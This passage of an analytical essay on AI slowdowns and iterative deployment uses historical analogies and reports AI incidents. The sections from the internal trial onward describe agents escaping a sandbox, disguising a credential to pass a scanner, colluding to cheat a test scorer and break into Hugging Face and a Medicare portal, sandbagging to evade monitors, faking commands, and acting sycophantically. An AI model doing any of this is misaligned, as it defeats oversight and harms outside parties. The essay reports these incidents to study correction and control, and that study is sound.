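Heninger also considered American Prohibition, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while manufacturing in general improved. He found no usable data on the cost of production, but people drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

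He offered several explanations for the lack of rebounds. Governments seldom repeal a restriction completely, and they often extend temporary ones. A ban also discourages investors and leads talented people to choose other careers. He compared AI with nuclear power, whose American construction costs fell in the 1960s and then rose steeply under tighter safety rules. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would cut costs by a factor of ten, but nobody expects the millionfold drop needed to return costs at once to the 1960s trend.

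The survey covers several hundred graphs, but very few show a pause with an outside cause, and even fewer show one that ended completely. It is still good evidence that rebounds are not routine after an interruption, though it is weaker evidence about a technology whose inputs keep growing at full speed while a treaty holds it back. Two arms control agreements are closer to that case.

### The nuclear test moratorium

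The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The halt covered only explosions, and all three countries kept designing and making weapons. The American stockpile roughly tripled in three years, from about 7,000 warheads to about 22,000.

On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, for which it had prepared in secret. It exploded the first bomb two days later. The United States responded with underground tests within weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

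| Year | Soviet tests | American tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 16 | 32 |
| 1958 | 34 | 77 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59 | 10 |
| 1962 | 79 | 96 |

How fully testing rebounded after the halt depends on the baseline year. At its 1958 rate, the Soviet Union would have carried out 170 tests in the five years to the end of 1962, and it carried out 172. The United States carried out 183, less than half as many as it would have at its 1958 rate. But 1958 was unusually busy because both countries hurried to finish tests before the halt. Measured against 1957, the Soviet Union carried out more than twice as many tests as expected, and the United States slightly more than expected. A limit on AI could cause a similar rush, because companies that knew it was coming would have a reason to start their largest training runs early.

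This case fits the overhang objection well in some respects. The restraint ended suddenly, work on methods had continued, and the side that had prepared for this gained a lead of several months. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, more than three times as powerful as any before it.

However, the number of tests doesn't measure capability. The giant bomb was too large to be a practical weapon, and by then both sides needed other improvements more than bigger explosions. If a ban on training runs ended the same way, a burst of new models would probably follow, but we can't infer from the Soviet tests how much more capable those models would be.

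### The naval building holiday

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined a pause with level caps. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers and agreed, with a few exceptions, to build no new ones for ten years. Each new ship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. After the pause, navies could replace ships that were 20 years old, on a schedule that spread construction over many years.

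That schedule was designed to end a pause gradually, but the three largest navies never used it that way. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan extended the holiday to the end of 1936, so their old ships all aged at the same time. Japan then gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed on 31 December 1936. Britain began two battleships the next day and three more by the end of July 1937. In November Japan began the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons became the heaviest battleship ever built.

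There was a burst of building, but ship size did not return to its earlier trend. The largest British warships had grown from about 18,000 tons in 1906 to about 42,000 in 1920. At that rate, the record would have reached about 150,000 tons by the time Japan completed the *Yamato* in 1941. The size of harbours and docks would have prevented that even without a limit, which is a good reason not to assume that growth will return to its old trend once a limit is lifted.

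British industry had also lost some of its ability to build battleships. With few orders for heavy guns and armour during the holiday, manufacturers cut capacity and skilled workers left. When Britain rearmed, it had to buy some of its armour plate from Czechoslovakia, and shortages of gun mountings delayed ships. This supports Heninger's point about demand for inputs. A limit on AI that left chipmakers with few customers might have a similar effect.

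Other kinds of warship had kept advancing. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a navy could build, so navies competed in cruisers until the 1930 treaty restricted them too. Japan and the United States each turned two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. AI developers under a limit on training could likewise move their effort to methods or products that it didn't cover.

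We can't tell from the late 1930s how large a rebound the treaty caused, because the threat of war would have produced a building boom anyway. The rivalry behind that threat had also helped to end the treaty, just as rivalry helped to end the test moratorium. An AI agreement may also be most likely to break when the parties are most eager to race, which would make a planned, gradual ending hard to carry out.

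### Limiting or defusing the stockpile

The simplest remedy is for the rule to specify how the restraint will end. Stein-Perlman preferred a gradually rising ceiling over one that expires on a fixed date. A rate limit is already a gradually rising ceiling, but it still needs protection against sudden repeal, a court ruling, or a scare about a foreign rival.

The danger is greatest in plans that deliberately expand computing power while holding capability back, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Software progress mostly stops from about 2030, while the supply of chips keeps growing so that companies can run safer but less efficient systems.

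*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a 2026 critique by the research group Forethought, calculated how fast an intelligence explosion could be if this deal failed. Total computing power would grow about 100 times by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimated that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

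Banned methods would add to a later jump. Under Plan A, researchers must publish new algorithms, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could use all the banned ones at once. Forethought pointed out that each side would be tempted to move first for fear that another would do this. But it thought this drawback was small for anyone already convinced that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, since a faster one could hardly be worse.

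#### A mutual threat to destroy computing power

*AI 2040* addresses this risk with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's computing power, so the violator could not use its stockpile in a race.

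*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. *AI 2040* goes further by placing the data centres where a rival can easily destroy them.

Forethought doubted that the threat would work. An intelligence explosion that lasts days could be over before inspectors noticed it, and the violator could copy its models elsewhere before losing its data centres. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear powers from attacking, but under Plan A it would stop a country from punishing a violation, because its own data centres would be destroyed in return.

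Carrying out the threat would also leave China further behind the United States. In 2040 China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States. Both countries would also have older chips in storage that the threat could not reach, but the United States would have ten times as many, so China would fall from about half the American level to about a tenth. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and would lose its own in return.

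Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objected that nothing reveals an AI violation as clearly as radar reveals a missile launch, so experts might disagree about whether a violation had happened. A country whose economy depended less on chips could also trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present race.

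Forethought suggested that if the stockpile grew large enough, reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. Lifland and colleagues considered such a mechanism less important for a slowdown within the United States alone, which could not last as long and so would leave less unused computing power.

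#### Limiting the supply of chips

If the supply of chips grows no faster than permitted use, the gap shown in the table never appears. Limiting the supply is practical for governments because a few companies design the most advanced chips and a few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China could jointly control where new chips go and locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. The same controls could restrict how many chips the factories make.

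Forethought leaned towards an alternative in which governments would ban new chip factories and additional computing power, and developers would advance slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, the jump in capability would be much smaller. But software is easier than chips to steal or hide, so secret projects would benefit more. Developers would also lose a safety advantage. With plenty of chips, they can run large models that reason in text people can read, whereas progress through software may favour smaller models whose reasoning is unreadable.

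Forethought was unsure which approach is safer overall, but thought governments should start by limiting chips because that choice is easier to reverse. If software progress proves too dangerous, they can allow more chips, although building them takes time. If they instead start by building up chips and later find they can't detect cheating, they will have to persuade owners to destroy some of the most valuable machines in the world.

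## What has releasing AI in steps shown so far?

AI companies have been testing the correction argument since 2019. They release a model, watch what goes wrong, and use what they learn to make the next one safer. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Like a speed limit, it relies on the hope that people will find and fix a problem before a much stronger model arrives, but it lets a company move from one model to the next as quickly as it likes.

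### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text. The company published only the smallest of four versions because it feared malicious uses of the largest. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers called this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May OpenAI adopted a plan for a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each.

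The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. It also shows how credible people found each version's text in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

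The last step raised the credibility of GPT-2's text by only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the step before, and this small increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Other partners found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company had estimated in August that a usable detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. Nine months after the announcement, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

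OpenAI learned something from each stage, but it had no serious fault to correct. The full model existed from the start, so the company was spacing out access to a finished system without slowing capability growth. Much of the evidence came from research groups that OpenAI allowed to study the unreleased version, which was closer to what Gans called lab learning than to learning through use.

Meanwhile, other developers caught up. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large as the largest version of GPT-2. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

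### One leap or many steps

OpenAI explained its reasoning for iterative deployment in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, with systems suddenly going from solving toy problems to being able to change the world. If AGI arrives that way, developers can only practise for the leap, so they should treat today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI cited its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example.

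By 2025 the company saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and releasing models helps safety.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought the statement pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. GPT-2 does fit the company's contrast badly, because OpenAI released it in four steps and studied the effects of each. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quoted an earlier version of the statement that called this caution "disproportionate", which OpenAI later changed to the more flattering "outsized".

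The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, objected in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that "continuous" was unclear, and criticised OpenAI for relying on unproven assumptions. Progress can be continuous and still too fast for people to correct problems in time, as in Davidson's example of software that improves faster with every doubling. OpenAI's statement sets no minimum time between steps. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, so evidence is needed on whether fixes carry over.

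### Five days of flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the fault to several changes in training, including a new reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

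Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But it did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and launched it, which it later said was the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days. The product had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

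OpenAI corrected the fault quickly because people could see it in ordinary conversations and the company had an older version to go back to. People would not see the faults of a model that hid them, and going back to an older version would not remove copies that a model had made of itself elsewhere. The episode also only partly supports learning through use, because the testers' doubts could have led OpenAI to the problem before launch. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and a slower schedule would have left more time to investigate those doubts.

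Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat deception and other bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement.

### A trial inside the company

The closest match to the theory comes from a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. When the model ran into a restriction, it often looked for a way round it, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user.

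In one test, researchers told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but the task instructions called for publishing them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer it was running on, and published the results. In another test, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model got past the scanner by splitting the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoining them later.

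OpenAI suspended access and turned these incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since each one may look harmless by itself. When the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and everything they missed was low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks.

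In this case, people noticed a mild problem, understood it and fixed it before allowing wider use. But OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, one day after a security alert led it to discover that other agents were breaking into computer systems inside and outside the company.

### The Hugging Face incident

Those agents were taking a difficult hacking test and had been helping each other cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn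 how to fool the program that scored the test.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problem began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent left the first message during training. One team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the next warning did not know how significant this was. That warning came on 4 July, when the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. The security team blocked one route of attack and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

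The security team had repaired the damage without knowing its cause. OpenAI detected the wider problem on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI already had a tool that could have shortened this. It used other AI systems to monitor its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding, but not during these tests. The company later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Slower growth would have helped here only if someone had used the time to extend the monitoring.

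After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release and moved staff to safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company has since begun requiring monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When a very severe alert arrives, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

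OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, which was released on 3 September, reflects some of these lessons. It covers unintended communication between agents and a test that offers the model a tempting way to cheat on hard problems from the same hacking exercise. Six days later, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

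### A breach that Australia learned of in September

On 19 June 2026, while the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were still in training, an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the episode from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then hacked another agency's portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

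OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of test and training runs. The company emailed the agency on 10 September, using a public address for security tips. Agency staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Australian prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

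Most of the delay came before anyone in Australia could act. OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to send the email, and the agency then started repairs in less than a week. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the model behind the breach several times.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

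This time OpenAI found the problem before release and acted on it, as it had promised to do after the sycophancy episode. The failure also suggests that earlier fixes had not fully carried over to GPT-6.1 Astra. In August OpenAI had announced new training to keep models within their original task and permissions, but the model still fell short there. It may have been too far along in development to benefit from all of the new training.

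OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model met the OpenAI standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) devotes a section to one kind of deception, so the company was at least looking for the problem. By early December the model had been in use for less than three weeks, which is too short to know whether the fix will last through long use or the next round of training.

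### How long did correction take?

The table compares the four cases with public dates. The last column applies the earlier formula, assuming capability doubles every four months.

| Case | Problem began | OpenAI recognised it | Correction | Total time | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | Old version back on 29 April | 5 days | 1.03 times |
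| Hugging Face | 12 May 2026 | 19 July | New safeguards announced 26 August | 106 days | 1.8 times |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 12 August | Repairs under way by 14 September | 87 days | 1.6 times |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public | By 28 September 2026 | Successor released 17 November | 50 days from shelving | 1.3 times |

Correcting each of the two hacks took longer than about ten weeks, the most a correction can take if capability is to grow by less than half in the meantime. If capability had doubled only once a year, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.2 during each correction. Slower growth would therefore have kept the gap small, even if the company had reacted just as slowly.

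But recognition took more than 60% of the time in both cases. OpenAI could have improved fastest by running monitors it already had and passing on warnings its staff had already seen. That would have cost much less than slowing its research, although a company in less of a hurry might have been more likely to do it.

The correction argument held up best where the fault was easy to see and worst with agents that could act on the outside world without anyone watching. Companies are now building such agents, so the five-day rollback of 2025 is a poor guide to how long future corrections will take.

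### Exposure before release

OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal. Both still affected outsiders, and a rule about release dates would not have changed either incident.

Iterative deployment originally meant releasing each model early enough for the public to learn from it. Now companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic was asking its researchers how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not yet released. Shelving a release doesn't undo this internal exposure, since the company still has the model.

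When a model stays inside a company, only the company can learn from it unless it invites others in. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack saw almost no data from before 7 July or after 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the company's safeguards worked. The Decoder reported that METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to independent investigation, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major developers. Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

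Staged access can still protect outsiders by giving them time to repair weaknesses in their systems before a model is widely available. For this reason, OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra, which it rated as critically dangerous in cybersecurity, only to businesses. Anthropic had restricted Mythos for similar reasons. In the first weeks of its programme for securing important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and the difficulty shifted from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. Early access therefore helps defenders only if it gives them enough time to patch the flaws they find.

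### Models that are harder to watch

OpenAI's main remedy after July was to monitor its models' written reasoning. But the company found that the reasoning of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer model had more control over what it wrote. In tests of whether it could evade a monitor, it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming.

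With weaker monitoring, developers would take longer to recognise problems. If recognising the Hugging Face problem had taken 136 days instead of 68, and the later steps had taken the same time, correction would have lasted 174 days. Capability would have grown by a factor of 2.7 in that time, instead of 1.8. To keep the factor at 1.8, developers would have to slow capability growth from doubling every four months to doubling about every six and a half.

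Records of what agents did may also become less trustworthy. The outside investigators found that in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had pretended to run one command while running another. These small experiments were easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but the people reviewing the incident relied on the same transcripts.

### Failures that people survived

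The table includes only failures that people found and survived. Unnoticed failures can't appear there, so the true average correction time may be longer. At the end of August, for example, outsiders would have missed the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had already recorded it.

Even a long list of harmless failures wouldn't show that the risk of catastrophe is low. If each serious failure carried a 7% chance of catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing forty in a row without one. This calculation also assumes that future failures will resemble past ones, but the same misbehaviour can do more damage as models become more capable.

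In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, doubted that the next warning would be as clear. She compared the attack with typical cheating from six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. In the attack, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted any one of them. She thought another jump of that size could lead agents to try to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that they would probably be capable of it within six months. The agents in the attack made little effort to hide from people, but she thought they easily could have if they had tried.

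Some evidence points against such a dark reading. The investigators found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI reported that some agents read the message board and refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. A reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task. But for people trying to correct an agent, its motive matters less than whether they can see what it is doing, even if it hides its actions only for the sake of a test score.

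### Releases and the race

Releasing models in steps may also make the steps come faster. A release earns money for the next model and shows rivals what is possible. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed accelerating an unsafe race among the possible harms of deployment. OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous releases if such harms came to outweigh the benefits.

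AI developers are visibly competing. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as striving to regain the initiative. Even an accidental release can help rivals. OpenAI's long-running model went against instructions and published results on a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results, but other participants in the same public contest had already seen them. Six successive record-breaking entries cited them, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

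It is much harder to say how much releases speed up AI progress overall. GPT-2's imitators needed only a published description to get started, and companies would still compete for staff, investment and research results if they kept every model private. The public would then face larger jumps in capability when a company did release a model. So the effect on competition is a reason to space releases out, but a weak reason to stop them.

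OpenAI has not spaced out its releases so far. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, with smaller models and a shelved one in between. Correcting either of the summer's two hacks took longer than the 75 days between those two releases.

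## What happened when other risky technologies were slowed on purpose?

OpenAI chose the intervals between its own models. In other fields, regulators and scientists have imposed intervals and step sizes on risky work for decades, so there is a record of what such limits achieve. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called cars, aeroplanes and drugs the best analogies for AI at its current stage, but thought the most powerful systems might soon look more like material for nuclear weapons. Drug trials, nuclear reactors and stock markets all have speed limits, and genetic engineering began under rules that let researchers advance only in steps.

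### One volunteer at a time

When doctors first test a new drug on people, they usually start with a small dose, watch the volunteers, and then give the next group more. This is called dose escalation. The trial's maximum dose is a level cap. Escalation also limits the size and timing of each increase, because doctors can't tell from animal tests exactly what dose will start to harm people.

On 13 March 2006, the research company Parexel gave six healthy men at a London hospital an antibody called TGN1412, and gave two other men a placebo. The German firm TeGenero had designed the antibody to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the six men received 0.1, one five-hundredth as much. Later groups were to get 0.5, 2 and then 5 milligrams per kilogram. The plan limited how much the dose rose between groups but did little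 to limit the pace within a group, where staff started a new infusion about every ten minutes.

The men began to feel ill roughly an hour after their infusions. The number of people exposed before the first warning is approximately:

people exposed = 1 + (delay before symptoms / interval between doses), rounded down

With doses given 10 minutes apart and a 60-minute delay before symptoms, seven of the eight people would have been dosed by the time the first one reacted. With two hours between doses, only one would have been. The six men who received the drug all survived. *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (Wilkinson, 2006) states that all six suffered multiple organ failure and that doctors had to amputate fingers and toes.

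The British medicines regulator blamed the drug. It concluded, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*, that the antibody had a biological effect in humans that apparently adequate tests had not predicted. Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, thought the regulator was "covering its back". He told the BMJ, for *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, that dosing the men one at a time could have meant fewer serious reactions. Both explanations can be true. The drug would have made the first volunteer ill whatever the interval between doses, but six men fell ill because that interval was only ten minutes.

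The starting dose was also much larger than it looked. TGN1412 worked by binding to a receptor called CD28 on the immune system's T cells. The share of receptors that an antibody occupies follows a standard formula:

share occupied = concentration / (concentration + K)

TGN1412 occupies half of its receptors at a concentration of about 2 nanomoles per litre. A dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram produces about 17 nanomoles per litre in the blood, enough to occupy about 90% of the receptors. A dose a hundred times smaller would have occupied about 8%. So although 0.1 milligrams per kilogram was tiny compared with the monkeys' dose, a larger dose could have had little additional effect in a human. The monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines, the signalling molecules that later overwhelmed the volunteers. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, lists this among the results that should have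 prompted more caution. Another review, *Living in LALA land*, reports a later explanation for the monkeys' mild reaction, which is that the receptor, CD28, is distributed differently on monkey and human cells.

The British government appointed an expert group under the immunologist Gordon Duff, which made 22 recommendations. According to Pharmafile's summary of the group's interim report, *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*, only one person should receive the first dose in trials like this one, and staff should then wait long enough for reactions to develop before dosing anyone else. The group wanted the interval to depend on the drug, its target and the kind of reaction it might cause, rather than be a fixed number of hours. It also endorsed basing the starting dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans instead of the largest amount that seemed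 harmless in animals. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006) described this approach to dosing as conservative.

In 2007 European regulators issued a guideline on first human trials, but it did not prevent another disaster. In January 2016 volunteers in the French city of Rennes took daily doses of a drug from the Portuguese company Bial. Earlier groups had taken up to 20 milligrams a day without serious trouble, and the next group took 50. One man went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day. The following morning, while his illness was still unexplained, staff gave the other five their next dose. The first man died, and the other five also went to hospital. An interval between volunteers would have had to last several days to catch this reaction, and it would have helped only if staff had stopped dosing when the first man fell ill. OpenAI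 made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face attack, when it resumed testing without finding the cause of an outage.

European regulators then tightened their rules (VBB, *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation*, 2017). The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) recommends that one person in each group receive the drug before the rest, so the precaution applies at every new dose, not just the first. The agency's summary, *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials*, also lists criteria for stopping a trial, a rolling review of safety data, and rules for moving to the next dose.

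A Russian company later restarted trials of TGN1412 under a new name, starting with a dose a thousand times smaller than the one in London. Doctors raised the dose in small steps over several groups of volunteers to 0.007 milligrams per kilogram, still about a fourteenth of the London dose. The volunteers had no cytokine storm, and their blood showed signs of the calming effect on the immune system that TeGenero had hoped for, so the drug was usable at a dose that the original trial had skipped.

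Dose escalation in drug trials is the strongest precedent for limiting the step size of AI, but the two differ in three ways. A doctor knows the size of a dose increase before giving it, while a developer learns how capable a model is only after training it. A drug's harm is confined to the volunteer, but an AI agent that goes wrong can affect people who never agreed to take part, as the Medicare portal breach did. An AI model can also behave well in early tests because it detects that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

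### Genetic engineering moved in steps, and in Europe it stopped

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which has a relative that lives in the human gut, and some people feared that a laboratory would create a new disease or spread cancer genes. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume.

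They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines. These set four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. They also ranked the bacteria, and in the middle rank no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions. The guidelines banned growing more than 10 litres of culture if the DNA was known to make harmful products, and they banned all deliberate release into the environment.

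The guidelines were a series of safety gates with limits on the scale of each step, and none of them set a speed in experiments per year. They worked in steps because nobody could estimate the risk. Precautions could start strict and loosen as evidence arrived, whereas a fixed cap would have been either too loose or too tight, and nobody could have known which.

The gates slowed the work. Researchers had to wait for Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, to breed a strain of *E. coli* weak enough for the middle rank. The strain needed nutrients that only a laboratory would supply, and bile salts killed it. Curtiss had expected to take weeks, but he needed more than a year. Competition also strained the rules. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed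 the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Scientists got evidence about the risks quickly because they went looking for it. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infectious disease specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily be turned into one that causes epidemics. NIH scientists also tested something close to the worst case. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Bacteria that carried one copy of the virus's DNA did not infect the mice. NIH relaxed its rules from 1979 and had exempted most routine experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

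The dangers people feared most in 1975 turned out to be small, so the guidelines should not be credited with preventing a disaster. They do show that people can loosen a precaution within a few years when someone has the job of collecting evidence and the authority to act on it.

The European Union's law on releasing genetically modified organisms, Directive 2001/18/EC, follows a "step by step" principle. Developers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, and may take the next step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones supports it. A new crop might go from a greenhouse to a small field, then to larger trials, and then to market.

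In practice, applications often stalled at the last step. The EU approved no new genetically modified products between October 1998 and May 2004. After the United States, Canada and Argentina complained, a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the EU had kept an unofficial moratorium and caused undue delay. The directive, which took effect midway through the moratorium, did not end the delays. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to have its maize 1507 approved for planting. The EU's food safety agency gave a favourable opinion in 2005, and in 2013 a European court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. In early 2014, 19 of the 28 member governments opposed approving the maize. That was too few to reject it under the voting rules, but the Commission still did not approve it.

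People who wanted no such crops at all may consider this a success, but it means the rule worked as a ban, which its wording doesn't call for. The American and European systems both depended on evidence. NIH could change its own guidelines when the evidence came in, while the European procedure let a favourable assessment go without a decision for years because too few governments would vote for or against approval and there was no binding deadline. A safety gate for AI would have the same weakness if it didn't specify who makes the decision when experts are satisfied but politicians are not.

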